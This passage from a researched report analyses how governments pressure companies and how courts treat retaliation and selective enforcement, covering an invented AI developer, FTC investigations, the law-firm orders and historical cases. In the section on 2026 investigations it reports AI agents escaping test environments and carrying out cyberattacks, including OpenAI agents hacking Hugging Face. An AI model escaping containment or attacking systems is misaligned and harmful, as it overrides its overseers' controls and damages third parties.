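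The Court had practical reasons for making it hard for defendants to get prosecutors' files. Judges are poorly placed to second-guess how prosecutors spend their time, and handing over the files would delay trials and reveal enforcement strategy. Many defendants would allege bias if that were enough to get the files. But a defendant needs evidence about other suspects to see the files, and much of that evidence is in them.

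### An invented developer asks for the files

Suppose an AI developer called Larkfield publicly opposes a government surveillance program, and the president calls it an enemy of the country. Five months later, federal prosecutors charge it with fraud. Larkfield had told business customers that its model had passed 40 safety tests, but the company had run only 31 of them. Larkfield believes that its rivals made similar claims, and it asks the judge for the prosecutors' emails.

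The president's remark is some evidence of purpose, but Larkfield still has to connect it to the prosecutors. To show effect, Larkfield needs a rival that prosecutors could have charged but did not. Only a handful of companies train comparable models, and prosecutors can distinguish each from Larkfield. One exaggerated its results in a blog post but not in a contract. Another corrected its claim within a week. A third may have run fewer tests than Larkfield, but its records are confidential, and Larkfield's only evidence is a news story quoting a former employee. Prosecutors may be secretly investigating a fourth, so they may not have spared it.

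The judge denies the request, so Larkfield never learns what the emails contain. At trial, the jury decides whether the company deceived its customers and does not consider why prosecutors investigated it.

Larkfield would have a much stronger case if all the developers had signed the same public pledge to run the 40 tests and an outside evaluator had publicly reported that two others also fell short. It could then name companies that had made the same false statement and show that the government had reason to know. Common safety standards and public audits would make it easier to hold developers to their promises and to detect favouritism.

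### Probable cause and retaliation suits

Larkfield could instead sue the officials for retaliating against its criticism of the surveillance program. Probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing that someone committed a crime, would then be another obstacle.

William Moore's company made machines that read addresses on mail, and he lobbied against the Postal Service's plans, which favoured a different technology. Postal inspectors investigated him, and prosecutors charged him and his company. A judge acquitted them for lack of evidence before they had to present a defence. Moore then sued the inspectors. In *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), more than 17 years after the indictment, the Supreme Court held that he had to prove that the prosecution lacked probable cause. The Court reasoned that the inspectors might have been hostile to Moore, but a prosecutor, whom he could not sue, had made the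 decision to charge him. A lack of probable cause would make it easier to believe that the inspectors' hostility caused the charges.

*Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019) extended the rule to arrests. Police arrested Russell Bartlett for disorderly conduct at an Alaskan winter sports festival, and he said an officer had taunted him for refusing to talk to them earlier. He lost because the police had probable cause. But the Court left an exception for offences that police usually ignore. If officers arrest a vocal critic for jaywalking at a junction where everybody jaywalks, the critic can sue if there is objective evidence that officers leave other jaywalkers alone.

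In *Gonzalez v. Trevino* (2024), the Court made the exception easier to use. Sylvia Gonzalez, a Texas councilwoman, had searched a decade of local records and found no one else charged for conduct like hers. The Court held that she did not need to name a specific person who had done the same thing and not been arrested. An AI developer facing a charge that no one has brought before could use the same kind of evidence. However, the exception concerns arrests, so it is less clear that it would help Larkfield, which is complaining about a prosecution.

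Larkfield did misdescribe its tests, so prosecutors likely had probable cause, which would probably defeat its suit. The probable-cause rule protects honest officials from suits by offenders who happen to be critics, but it also protects a vindictive official who singles out a critic guilty of some wrongdoing.

### Media Matters and the FTC

Media Matters was more successful because it challenged an investigation before there were any charges. After it reported in November 2023 that X, Elon Musk's social network, had placed companies' advertisements next to antisemitic posts, X sued, and the attorneys general of Texas and Missouri sent demands for documents. Federal judges blocked those demands as probable retaliation. In May 2025 the FTC sent its own demand, covering the group's finances and its methods for evaluating news sources. The agency did not explain what violation it was investigating,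 although the law requires it to.

That August, a district judge blocked the FTC's demand, and in October the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to keep the block in place during the FTC's appeal. Media Matters had to show that the Constitution protected its article, that the demand would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the article caused the demand. The FTC disputed only causation. The court did not consider whether the FTC had probable cause, which an agency does not need in order to investigate.

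The majority relied on several facts about the FTC's demand. Before his appointment, the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had talked about standing up to the "radical left" and investigating advertiser boycotts. He then hired three people who had publicly attacked Media Matters. The demand sought information about editorial decisions, lacked the required explanation, and followed almost two years of lawsuits and demands by others.

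The dissenting judge, Justin Walker, saw an ordinary antitrust investigation. The FTC suspected that advertisers were illegally coordinating boycotts of certain media, and it had sent 17 demands to trade associations, rating firms and advocacy groups. He noted that the Media Matters article was a year and a half old and did not mention the FTC, and that no decision-maker at the agency was on record as having said anything about Media Matters. Walker added that Ferguson had only done what he promised, as his predecessor Lina Khan had when she sued technology companies that she had criticized by name. This is a strong point, because voters can reasonably expect officials to have enforcement priorities. But it does not explain why the FTC needed to know how a news organization chose its sources for an antitrust inquiry, and the majority noted that the FTC had not shown that its other demands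 were as broad.

The FTC could still have won at trial, for instance by proving that it would have sent the demand regardless of the article. Instead it withdrew the demand on 16 April 2026, telling the court that a settlement with three advertising agencies had resolved the matter, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Drops Ad Boycott Data Demands Made to Media Matters, Others* (2026) reported that the FTC also dropped its demands to NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, and the Global Disinformation Index, both of which had also sued. Media Matters opposed ending the appeal without a ruling. On 4 May it announced a settlement, which it called a "complete and total victory" (Media Matters, 2026). By its account, the FTC promised never to send it a similar demand and confirmed that Media Matters was not a target.

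Because of the settlement, the appeals court issued no ruling after its October order, which the judges had stressed was preliminary and rested on unusual facts. A Supreme Court decision that spring gives other targets more help. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, an anti-abortion pregnancy centre was fighting a subpoena from New Jersey's attorney general. The justices unanimously recognized that a subpoena can itself harm First Amendment rights, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group. An AI developer could use these cases to go to court early, but it would need to show that the demand was already inhibiting its speech, and its case would be weaker if its main complaint was the legal bill.

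### Missouri's letters about chatbots

In 2024, a judge blocked a demand that Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, had made to Media Matters. In July 2025, Bailey wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because he considered their chatbots' answers misleading when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. His office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump* says that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini put Trump last, despite policies such as moving the US embassy to Jerusalem. It does not mention where Microsoft's Copilot placed him.

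Bailey demanded all internal records on how the companies selected or censored their chatbots' inputs, and an explanation of whether they trained their algorithms to treat political viewpoints differently. His legal theory was that the companies committed consumer fraud by advertising their products as neutral while distorting the facts. He also said they might lose the federal protection platforms have for content created by others.

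A ranking of presidents is a poor basis for a fraud case because it is an opinion, though a state may punish false advertising, and it is reasonable to ask whether a company that promises neutrality provides it. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* noted that Bailey was in effect complaining that companies did not censor their models enough, at the same time that Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, was accusing technology companies of disfavouring conservative views.

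The letters also show how hard it is to find a comparable company. Bailey did not write to xAI, Musk's AI company, although its chatbot Grok had praised Hitler on X that same week. Critics might see favouritism in this. Bailey could have replied that he was investigating answers to one question, and that Grok's posts were a different problem, which xAI had publicly acknowledged. It is unclear whether the four companies handed over any records or the office took the matter further. Bailey left for a senior post at the FBI that September.

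### Sparing Apple and Google

Challenging an official who spares a friend is even harder, because the friend will not sue and hardly anyone else can. The Supreme Court held in *Linda R.S. v. Richard D.* (1973) that private citizens have no legal interest in whether the government prosecutes someone else. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), it held that courts generally may not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

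TikTok is a striking recent example of selective enforcement. In 2024 Congress passed a law barring American companies from distributing or hosting the app unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, two days before it took effect. The penalty was up to $5,000 per user, so an app store that kept distributing TikTok to all of the app's roughly 170 million American users could in theory have owed $850 billion.

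Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn't* explains that the law banning TikTok allowed a single 90-day extension, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was under way. Trump instead repeatedly told the Justice Department not to enforce the law. In letters of 5 April 2025, collected in the Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), Attorney General Pam Bondi told Apple and Google that they had not violated the law and that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims against them. Her letters to Amazon and Microsoft also said that they had done nothing illegal, but did not include the waiver.

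Bondi's justification was that the president had found that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with his responsibilities for national security and foreign affairs, and that the law should not be read to override them. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, replied that the law was too clear to read that way, and that Congress has its own constitutional power over foreign commerce. Charlie Savage, a journalist who covers presidential power, compared the letters with President Obama's decision not to deport certain immigrants. Bondi went much further than Obama's officials, who had said they could revoke this protection and had not claimed that it made anyone's presence lawful.

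Rozenshtein thought the waiver would probably not bind a later administration. Techdirt's *Don't Worry About That Pesky Law Congress Passed* pointed out that the government has five years to bring a case, so a violation from April 2025 would remain punishable until April 2030, more than a year into the next presidential term. ByteDance gave up control of TikTok's American business to a joint venture in January 2026, but this alone does not erase earlier violations.

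In the letters, the administration asked for nothing in return, and it spared every company in the same position, not just its allies. Even so, Google, a frontier developer, came to depend on the attorney general's view of a very large potential liability. Google's lawyers would remember that liability even if no official mentioned it.

Allegations of favouritism also involve OpenAI. Axios reported on 17 November 2026 that Democrats in Congress wanted to know whether outside companies had influenced the Justice Department's position in a copyright dispute involving OpenAI. Their questions don't show that this happened, but Congress may be the only body able to find out.

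### Investigations of AI developers in 2026

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and the agency planned to make executives testify, a person familiar with the investigation told Axios. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

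The FTC's stated concern is harm to consumers, and it had good reason to investigate. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported AI agents escaping from test environments and carrying out cyberattacks. In one case, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

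Some details might still worry a critic of the agency. Ferguson is in charge, and a district judge had found that his demand to Media Matters was likely to be retaliatory. The probe also covers METR, which *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes as a safety watchdog. It became public a day after the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Officials gave inconsistent accounts of when it began. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one official dated it to "a few weeks" earlier but also said that it preceded the Hugging Face incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July. A spokesperson said that the agency had opened it in the summer.

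None of this shows a political motive, and the news reports did not allege one. State officials, some of them Democrats, were pursuing OpenAI at the same time, which makes a partisan explanation less plausible. In June, a coalition of state attorneys general subpoenaed the company about its treatment of users, including minors (Goddard, 2026, *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a Democrat, served another subpoena after the Hugging Face attack (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Eight states then sued OpenAI on the day the FTC sent its demands.

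Anthropic has more reason than most to suspect retaliation. In February, Trump threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help agencies phase out its products. It is unclear whether prosecutors acted on the criminal part of the threat. The FTC's demand is the closest thing to a civil investigation known to have followed, but the agency gave unrelated reasons for it and sent one to OpenAI too.

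If Anthropic challenged the demand, it could cite Trump's post and the August ruling that the administration had cut the company off to punish protected speech (CBS News, *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*). But it would have to connect the president's hostility to Ferguson's decision, and explain why Ferguson sent a similar demand to a rival that had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

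## How have governments pressed other companies, and what came of it?

Companies that suspect a political motive behind government pressure rarely get the files that would prove it. Older cases can reveal more, because officials sometimes described afterwards what they had done, or a court, a congressional committee or an inspector general obtained the records. These cases also show what happened to companies that gave in or resisted.

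### The steel price fight of 1962

President Kennedy wanted to hold down inflation, and steel prices affected the cost of cars, machinery and buildings. In the spring of 1962 his administration persuaded the steelworkers' union to accept a modest contract, and he believed the companies would keep prices steady in return. On 10 April Roger Blough, chairman of U.S. Steel, went to the White House and handed Kennedy an announcement that the company would raise its prices by $6 a ton, about 3.5%. Most of the other large producers followed the next day.

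No law allowed Kennedy to set steel prices, so he used other powers. He denounced the executives at a press conference. The Defense Department steered orders to companies that had not raised their prices. It ordered about $5 million of submarine armour plate from Lukens Steel, which had lost the 1940 Supreme Court case over the government's freedom to choose its suppliers. The Justice Department, under Kennedy's brother Robert, began a grand jury investigation, and FBI agents telephoned a reporter in the middle of the night to check a remark by the president of Bethlehem Steel.

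Officials also called executives they knew at smaller producers and asked them to hold their prices. Inland Steel announced on 13 April that it would. Bethlehem cancelled its increase that afternoon, and U.S. Steel did the same within hours, three days after Blough's visit.

The evidence of coercion is strong, because Robert Kennedy later described in an oral history interview how he had sent the FBI to question the steel executives and gone after their records. It is less certain that the threats decided the outcome, because customers could have bought from Inland instead, and Bethlehem gave that as its reason for backing down. Some of the government's conduct was also ordinary, since any large buyer prefers cheaper steel and near-identical price rises within a day are a fair reason for an antitrust inquiry. President Kennedy's victory was brief, and in April 1963 he let the companies raise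 prices on selected products.

### Qwest and the National Security Agency

Much of what is known about the National Security Agency's (NSA) dealings with Qwest, a telephone company in Denver, comes from Joseph Nacchio, its former chief executive, who was defending himself against criminal charges. Nacchio said in court papers that he met NSA officials on 27 February 2001 to discuss a large contract for the agency's computer and telephone systems, and that they also asked for something he believed was illegal. He said that he refused and that the agency then denied Qwest work it had expected. A judge released the papers in 2007 with the request blacked out. *USA Today* had reported in 2006 that Qwest, unlike other large telephone companies, had refused to give the agency its customers' call records.

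Prosecutors charged Nacchio in 2005 with insider trading, accusing him of selling stock in early 2001 when he knew Qwest was likely to miss its public revenue targets. He answered that he had been optimistic because he expected secret government contracts. The jury heard little of this, because the material was classified and the judge restricted its use. The jurors convicted him in April 2007 on 19 of 42 counts, covering $52 million of sales, and he served more than four years.

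There is some evidence that Qwest refused, since another of its executives told government investigators that the agency had expressed disappointment with the company's decision. But no public document shows that the refusal led Qwest to lose a contract or influenced the prosecutors. They had other reasons to investigate the company, which later corrected its accounts by billions of dollars. The evidence of coercion is therefore weak, although secrecy also prevented anyone from testing Nacchio's claim properly.

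### Operation Choke Point and the banks

Starting in 2013, the Justice Department tried to stop fraudulent merchants, many of them online lenders, from taking money out of consumers' accounts. Suing each merchant would have been slow, so the department focused on the banks that handled their payments, in an effort called Operation Choke Point. It sent more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment processors under a 1989 law against bank fraud. In January 2014 Four Oaks, a small North Carolina bank, agreed to pay $1.2 million over claims that it had ignored signs of fraud.

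Bank regulators were also issuing warnings. In 2011, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, published a list of high-risk merchants. The list included payday lenders and gun dealers, which are legal businesses in most states, alongside Ponzi schemes.

Some banks closed the accounts of lawful lenders. A bank that earned a few thousand dollars a year from a customer had little reason to risk a hostile examination. Similarly, a contractor may drop a designated AI model that it could lawfully keep. The lenders had no order to appeal, and the banks did not want to sue their own regulators. But a trade association of payday lenders sued in 2014, and the FDIC withdrew the list that summer.

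The Justice Department's internal ethics office found no misconduct by its lawyers, and the FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had played only a minor part in Operation Choke Point. But the inspector general described hostility to payday lending among senior FDIC staff. A House committee published an email in which an FDIC regional director wrote, "I literally cannot stand pay day lending." The Justice Department declared the operation over in 2017. Two years later the FDIC settled the lawsuit, acknowledging that some employees had acted against its policies towards payday lenders.

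There is good evidence that individual officials used supervision to push banks away from lawful customers, but weaker evidence of a coordinated campaign. No one can say how many accounts banks closed because of this pressure, since payday lenders have high rates of complaints and returned payments, and a bank could reasonably have dropped them anyway.

### Amazon and the JEDI contract

In 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Amazon was the favourite, but President Trump had long attacked its founder, Jeff Bezos, who also owned the *Washington Post*. Guy Snodgrass, a former Pentagon speechwriter, wrote in a book that Trump had told Defense Secretary James Mattis in 2018 to "screw Amazon" out of the contract, and that Mattis had not done so. In July 2019 Trump said publicly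 that he was getting "tremendous complaints" about the process. Mattis's successor, Mark Esper, ordered a review, and that October the department chose Microsoft.

Nobody is known to have demanded anything of Amazon. If Trump did influence the award, he was retaliating for the newspaper's coverage, and the retaliation would have served as a warning to other owners of news organizations.

Amazon sued in the Court of Federal Claims. In February 2020 a judge stopped work on the contract after finding that the Pentagon had probably made a mistake in evaluating part of Microsoft's bid. That finding did not require her to decide anything about Trump.

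That April the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the staff who evaluated the bids had not been pressured by the White House, or by senior officials who might have been in contact with the White House. But the inspector general "could not definitively determine" the full extent of contacts between the White House and senior Pentagon officials, because the White House had claimed presidential communications privilege and department lawyers told witnesses not to answer questions about them. The report therefore rules out an instruction to the evaluators but leaves open whether Trump influenced the people above them.

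In April 2021 the court refused to dismiss Amazon's claim of political interference. Amazon might then have been able to question senior officials under oath, but in July the Pentagon cancelled the contract, saying that its needs had changed. It later divided a replacement contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The court never ruled on whether political interference had affected the original award. The evidence of retaliation is moderate, because Trump's hostility to Amazon is documented but its effect on the award has not been established.

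### The law firms that settled and the law firms that sued

The 2025 campaign against large American law firms is the closest thing to a test of settling versus suing, because similar firms faced the same threat within a few weeks of each other and some settled while others sued. Trump warned during the 2024 election that his opponents' legal exposure "extends to Lawyers", and after winning he said his administration would be "going after" law firms, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) recounted.

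He then signed orders against five firms that had represented his opponents or employed lawyers who had investigated him. According to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*, the orders restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and officials, suspended their lawyers' security clearances, and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms. The disclosure requirement resembles the boycott that Hegseth later demanded against Anthropic, since it affected the firms' private clients.

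Paul Weiss, one of the five, settled on 20 March 2025, six days after Trump signed the order against it. Brad Karp, then its chairman, told staff the order "could easily have destroyed our firm". The firm had prepared a lawsuit, but clients had already said they could not stay, and Karp doubted that an injunction would bring them back. *WILL THE BIG COWERING LAW FIRMS NOW STAND UP TO TRUMP* (Michaels, 2026), a highly critical blog post, gives Karp's reasoning at length.

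Eight more firms settled before Trump signed orders against them: A&O Shearman, Cadwalader, Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins, Milbank, Simpson Thacher, Skadden and Willkie Farr. Some were facing federal inquiries into their diversity programmes. Paul Weiss had pledged $40 million of free legal work, and the nine firms' pledges totalled $940 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Law Firm Deals at Issue as Watchdog Sues DOJ for Details*. The firms also agreed to cut back or scrap diversity initiatives and to hire lawyers of varied political views, according to Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms*.

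For 19 months outsiders knew little about what the firms were doing under these settlements. In November 2026 Kirkland told three Democratic members of Congress that it had done 6,491 hours of free work for federal agencies and for an investment entity linked to a trade deal with Japan. It valued the work at $11.8 million, according to The Dispute Index's *Kirkland & Ellis free legal work for the Trump administration* (2026). ABA Journal's *Kirkland provided $11.8M in free legal work for Trump administration* (2026) reported that about $4 million of the work was for the Commerce Department and $2.2 million was for the Pentagon.

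That is less than a tenth of the $125 million Kirkland pledged, and little more than a thousandth of its 2024 revenue. The firm also turned down some requests, including work on renaming the Kennedy Center and on a veterans' group's defence of Trump's planned triumphal arch. Kirkland says this proves it kept its independence, while the lawmakers call the deal a corrupt bargain. Both could be partly right, since a firm can accept a deal under threat and still refuse particular tasks. The lawmakers also argue that the work may break the Antideficiency Act, which generally bars agencies from accepting free services. Kirkland says the act does not apply.

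The deals' other harms are harder to measure. Firms had described the deals as supporting causes such as helping veterans. After news emerged that some firms were working for the Commerce Department, which was negotiating tariffs, the lawmakers wrote that this work "clearly falls outside of the scope" of those descriptions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms With Trump Deals Probed by Democrats on Commerce Work*. A firm that advises the government on trade may also represent clients in trade disputes with the government.

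The deals did not keep the firms out of trouble either. Masnick, in *paul weiss*, a collection of posts on the blog Techdirt, quotes a *New York Times* report that in July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed all nine, along with four firms that had fought, for their communications with Boris Epshteyn, the Trump lawyer who had negotiated the deals. Some of the nine reportedly feared a new executive order if they resisted, the same threat they had made the deals to remove.

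The firms also seem to have avoided some work that no published agreement forbids. Norm Eisen, a lawyer who organizes legal challenges to Trump, used to get free help from Paul Weiss. As he prepared for possible disputes over the 2026 midterm elections, the firm was largely "on the sidelines", according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *Law Firms That Capitulated to Trump Are On the Sidelines* (2026). Avoiding such work may be more useful to the government than $11.8 million of free advice.

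Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and between May and June 2025 each won a permanent injunction that stopped the government from enforcing the president's order against it. Each case had a different judge, and presidents of both parties had appointed the judges. In Jenner's case, Judge John Bates found that the president had acted out of disdain for Andrew Weissmann, a former Jenner lawyer who had criticized him and worked on the Russia investigation. Bates called the attack on law firms "doubly violative of the Constitution", according to Axios' *Trump order hitting ex-Mueller prosecutor's firm is unconstitutional* (2025). Perkins Coie told the court, however, that clients had left in the first days after the order against it.

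The government's appeals have gone slowly. The Justice Department moved to drop them on 2 March 2026 and changed its mind the next day, Johnson (2026) reported for NPR in *Trump administration reverses course on law firms, vowing to appeal*. The appeals court in Washington let the case go on and heard argument on 14 May. According to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders*, the government's best hope was to restore the part of the orders that suspended security clearances, because courts are reluctant to review clearance decisions. Judge Neomi Rao, who later voted to uphold Anthropic's exclusion, was the most receptive to the government. Observers expected a ruling within weeks, but Michaels described the appeals as still pending on 5 November.

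Until the court rules, the firms that sued have to plan for the chance that the orders will return. Lauren Stiller Rikleen, who leads a lawyers' group that filed a brief in the case, said in the International Bar Association's *US presidency* that the president's habit in litigation is "to use time to his advantage".

On this evidence, suing worked better than Karp expected, and the firms that settled gave up less money and more independence than the headline pledges suggested. But the firms chose whether to sue or settle, which weakens the comparison. Those that sued were known mainly for litigation, and clients may admire a litigation firm that fights. Several of those that settled earn much of their income from mergers that need government approval. A frontier developer that sells to government contractors and needs export licences is in some ways more like the firms that settled.

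The orders are the strongest evidence of coercion in any American case here, since they named the firms, gave the reasons and spelled out the penalties. The evidence is less direct for firms that had received no order, but *Big Law's Billion-Dollar Capitulation* (Wehle, 2026) describes Kirkland's pledge as made to avoid one, and the timing supports that account.

### Ant Group and Nvidia in China

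Companies in China have no realistic prospect of suing over this kind of pressure. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba and its payments affiliate Ant Group, gave a speech in Shanghai criticizing financial regulators for stifling innovation. He said Chinese banks still had a "pawnshop" mentality. Regulators summoned him and Ant's executives on 2 November and published draft rules on online lending the same day. On 3 November the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's share sale, two days before trading was due to begin. The sale would have raised at least $34 billion, the most in history.

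The authorities wanted Ant to accept regulation as a financial company, and many observers thought they also wanted to discipline Ma. Ant apologized to investors and agreed to restructure. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023. That July the authorities fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan (nearly $1 billion) and indicated that the campaign was over. Ant then valued itself at about $79 billion for a share buyback, roughly a quarter of its value before the suspended listing.

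Regulators had serious grounds for concern about Ant, which arranged enormous numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of the lending on its own books, leaving banks with most of the risk if borrowers defaulted. The draft rules required lenders like Ant to fund at least 30% of loans made jointly with banks, which would have changed the value of the company investors were about to buy. But regulators had known about Ant's business for years and had approved the listing weeks earlier. The evidence that the speech determined the timing is therefore fairly strong, but no court ever examined it, and it rests on the sequence of events and on press reports citing unnamed officials, including a report that Xi Jinping made the decision himself.

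The Chinese government pressed Nvidia mainly through its customers. On 31 July 2025, soon after the US government allowed sales of the H20 chip to resume, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" that might let someone track the chips or shut them down. Nvidia denied that any existed. The suspicion had some basis, since American legislators had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, but the regulator published no evidence of a backdoor.

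Besides discouraging purchases of the H20, Chinese officials reportedly told large technology firms in September to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. Officials there often use such unpublished instructions, known as window guidance. Nvidia had nothing to appeal, because the instructions went to other companies. In October, Huang said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

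Beijing probably had several aims, including helping Chinese chip makers and gaining an advantage in trade talks. The summons is public, but the evidence for the instructions comes from unnamed sources. As in Choke Point, the companies that received the instructions had strong reasons to obey them and little reason to talk about them.

### How European procurement law would change the dispute

A European developer could not use the EU's AI Act to defend its limits on military use, because the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Constantin writes that a European lab that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on, with no designation to challenge and no regulator to appeal to.

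That is right about the AI Act but leaves out procurement law. A 2009 EU directive on defence and security purchasing gives bidders remedies that the Pentagon did not owe Anthropic. In most competitions the buyer must explain its decision to a losing bidder and wait at least ten days before signing with the winner. If the loser asks an independent body to review the decision during that time, the buyer generally cannot sign until the body has ruled on interim relief or on the case itself. The body can cancel an unlawful decision and award damages, and in serious cases can undo a contract already signed.

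The directive does contain something close to a supply-chain designation. A buyer may exclude a company that lacks "the reliability necessary to exclude risks to the security of the Member State", and may rely on secret intelligence to show it. A defence ministry might use this clause against a developer that insisted on a veto. But the exclusion would apply only to that purchase, and the review body could ask whether it was proportionate. The clause does not let a minister order contractors to cut their other ties with the company.

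If a ministry in an EU country demanded "all lawful uses" halfway through a contract, as the Pentagon did, a rival supplier might argue that removing the limits required a new competition. EU case law generally requires one when the parties change a public contract substantially. National law could help the ministry, though. French public bodies can unilaterally change some contract terms in the public interest, or end the contract, as long as they compensate the supplier.

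Governments can also avoid the directive by invoking the EU treaty, which lets member states protect their "essential security interests", particularly when buying arms. The Court of Justice requires them to show that departing from the normal rules is necessary, but European courts may defer to security agencies as readily as American courts do. Sweden's telecoms regulator barred Huawei's equipment from new 5G networks in 2020 on the advice of the security services, and Huawei lost its challenges in two Swedish courts.

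A company in Anthropic's position in Europe would therefore probably have learned the reasons earlier and had a chance to stop the decision before it took effect. It would have had less room to argue retaliation, because procurement remedies cover whether the buyer followed the rules and treated bidders equally. If the ministry had required unrestricted use in the next tender, the company would have lost the work in Europe too.

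### Comparing the cases

| Case | What officials wanted | Main lever | Company's response | Result | Evidence of coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel, 1962 | Lower prices | Defence orders, grand jury | Gave in | Increase cancelled in three days; some prices rose a year later | Strong; competition also mattered |
| Qwest, 2001 | Help with surveillance, reportedly | Contracts, allegedly | Refused | Lost expected work, by Nacchio's account | Weak; much is secret |
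| Choke Point, 2013–17 | An end to payment fraud; for some officials, to payday lending | Subpoenas, bank supervision | Some banks dropped customers; lenders sued | FDIC settled without paying | Good for some officials, weak for a campaign |
| JEDI, 2018–21 | No known demand | Contract award | Sued | Contract cancelled, then shared | Moderate; privilege blocked the inquiry |
| Law firms that settled, 2025 | Free work, less diversity hiring | Orders or the threat of them | Agreed | Modest work so far; new subpoenas | Strong for Paul Weiss, fairly strong for the rest |
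| Law firms that sued, 2025 | Punishment of past work | Orders | Sued | Four wins; appeals pending in November 2026 | Very strong |
| Ant Group, 2020–23 | Tighter regulation, and probably Ma's silence | Listing approval, fines | Complied | Lost about three quarters of its value | Fairly strong on timing |
| Nvidia in China, 2025 | Less reliance on American chips | Summons, guidance to buyers | Denied the accusation | Sales collapsed | Moderate; relies on unnamed sources |

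The table can show that each of these methods exists and roughly how it works. It also suggests that American companies do better in court when officials have put their reasons in writing, as in the orders against the law firms. Amazon and Nacchio had to argue from what officials might have said in private, and neither got a ruling on those claims.

Public cases cannot show how often pressure succeeds, because they are not typical. Suppose officials privately press 20 companies. Fifteen comply, and nobody hears about it. Five refuse, and officials publicly punish three of them. Someone who sees only those three will conclude that companies resist and that officials always retaliate. In fact, three quarters of the companies complied, and two of the five that refused were not punished.

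The law firms are a partial exception because Trump announced their settlements himself. Even so, Congress needed more than a year to get figures from one firm, and Skadden answered a similar request with three sentences, according to Law360's *Dems Slam Skadden's 'Nothing To See Here' Trump Deal Reply*. An AI developer that gave in to a private request might leave no trace except a reworded usage policy, and developers reword those policies for many ordinary reasons.

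## When does government pressure violate the First Amendment?

The law firms that sued in 2025 relied heavily on the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. It does not forbid pressure as such. A developer that wants its protection has to connect the pressure to speech, either its own or somebody else's, and courts use three doctrines to judge that connection:

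- If officials press a company to silence or abandon somebody else, courts ask whether they coerced an intermediary, such as a bookseller or a bank.
- If officials punish the speaker for something it said, courts call it retaliation.
- If officials offer a benefit only to those who say, or stop saying, something, courts ask whether the condition is unconstitutional.

One campaign can raise all three questions. An administration might pressure a critic's customers, cancel its own contracts with the critic, and then offer to restore those contracts if the critic keeps quiet.

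### Booksellers and credit cards

In 1956 Rhode Island created a commission to "encourage morality in youth". It could not ban a book or prosecute a bookseller, but it could recommend prosecutions. According to Justice William Brennan's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the commission sent distributors lists of publications that most of its members thought unfit for readers under 18, including *Playboy* and the novel *Peyton Place*. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 notices, which usually mentioned the commission's duty to recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what the firm had done. Silverstein stopped taking orders for the listed books and returned unsold copies to the publishers.

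Four publishers sued. The state argued that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein was free to ignore. The Court ruled for the publishers because Silverstein had reasonably read the notices as orders and obeyed them to avoid prosecution. Books had disappeared from sale without a hearing or a court ruling on whether they were obscene, and the state admitted that several were not. Officials may still advise a distributor privately if they genuinely want to help it obey a valid law, according to the passage reprinted in Oxford University Press' *American Constitutionalism*.

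Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented, arguing that distributors could have kept selling the books and defended them in court. But a wholesaler that loses a few titles has little reason to pay for a lawsuit, as the majority noted in explaining why publishers, who had more at stake, could sue over threats made to distributors.

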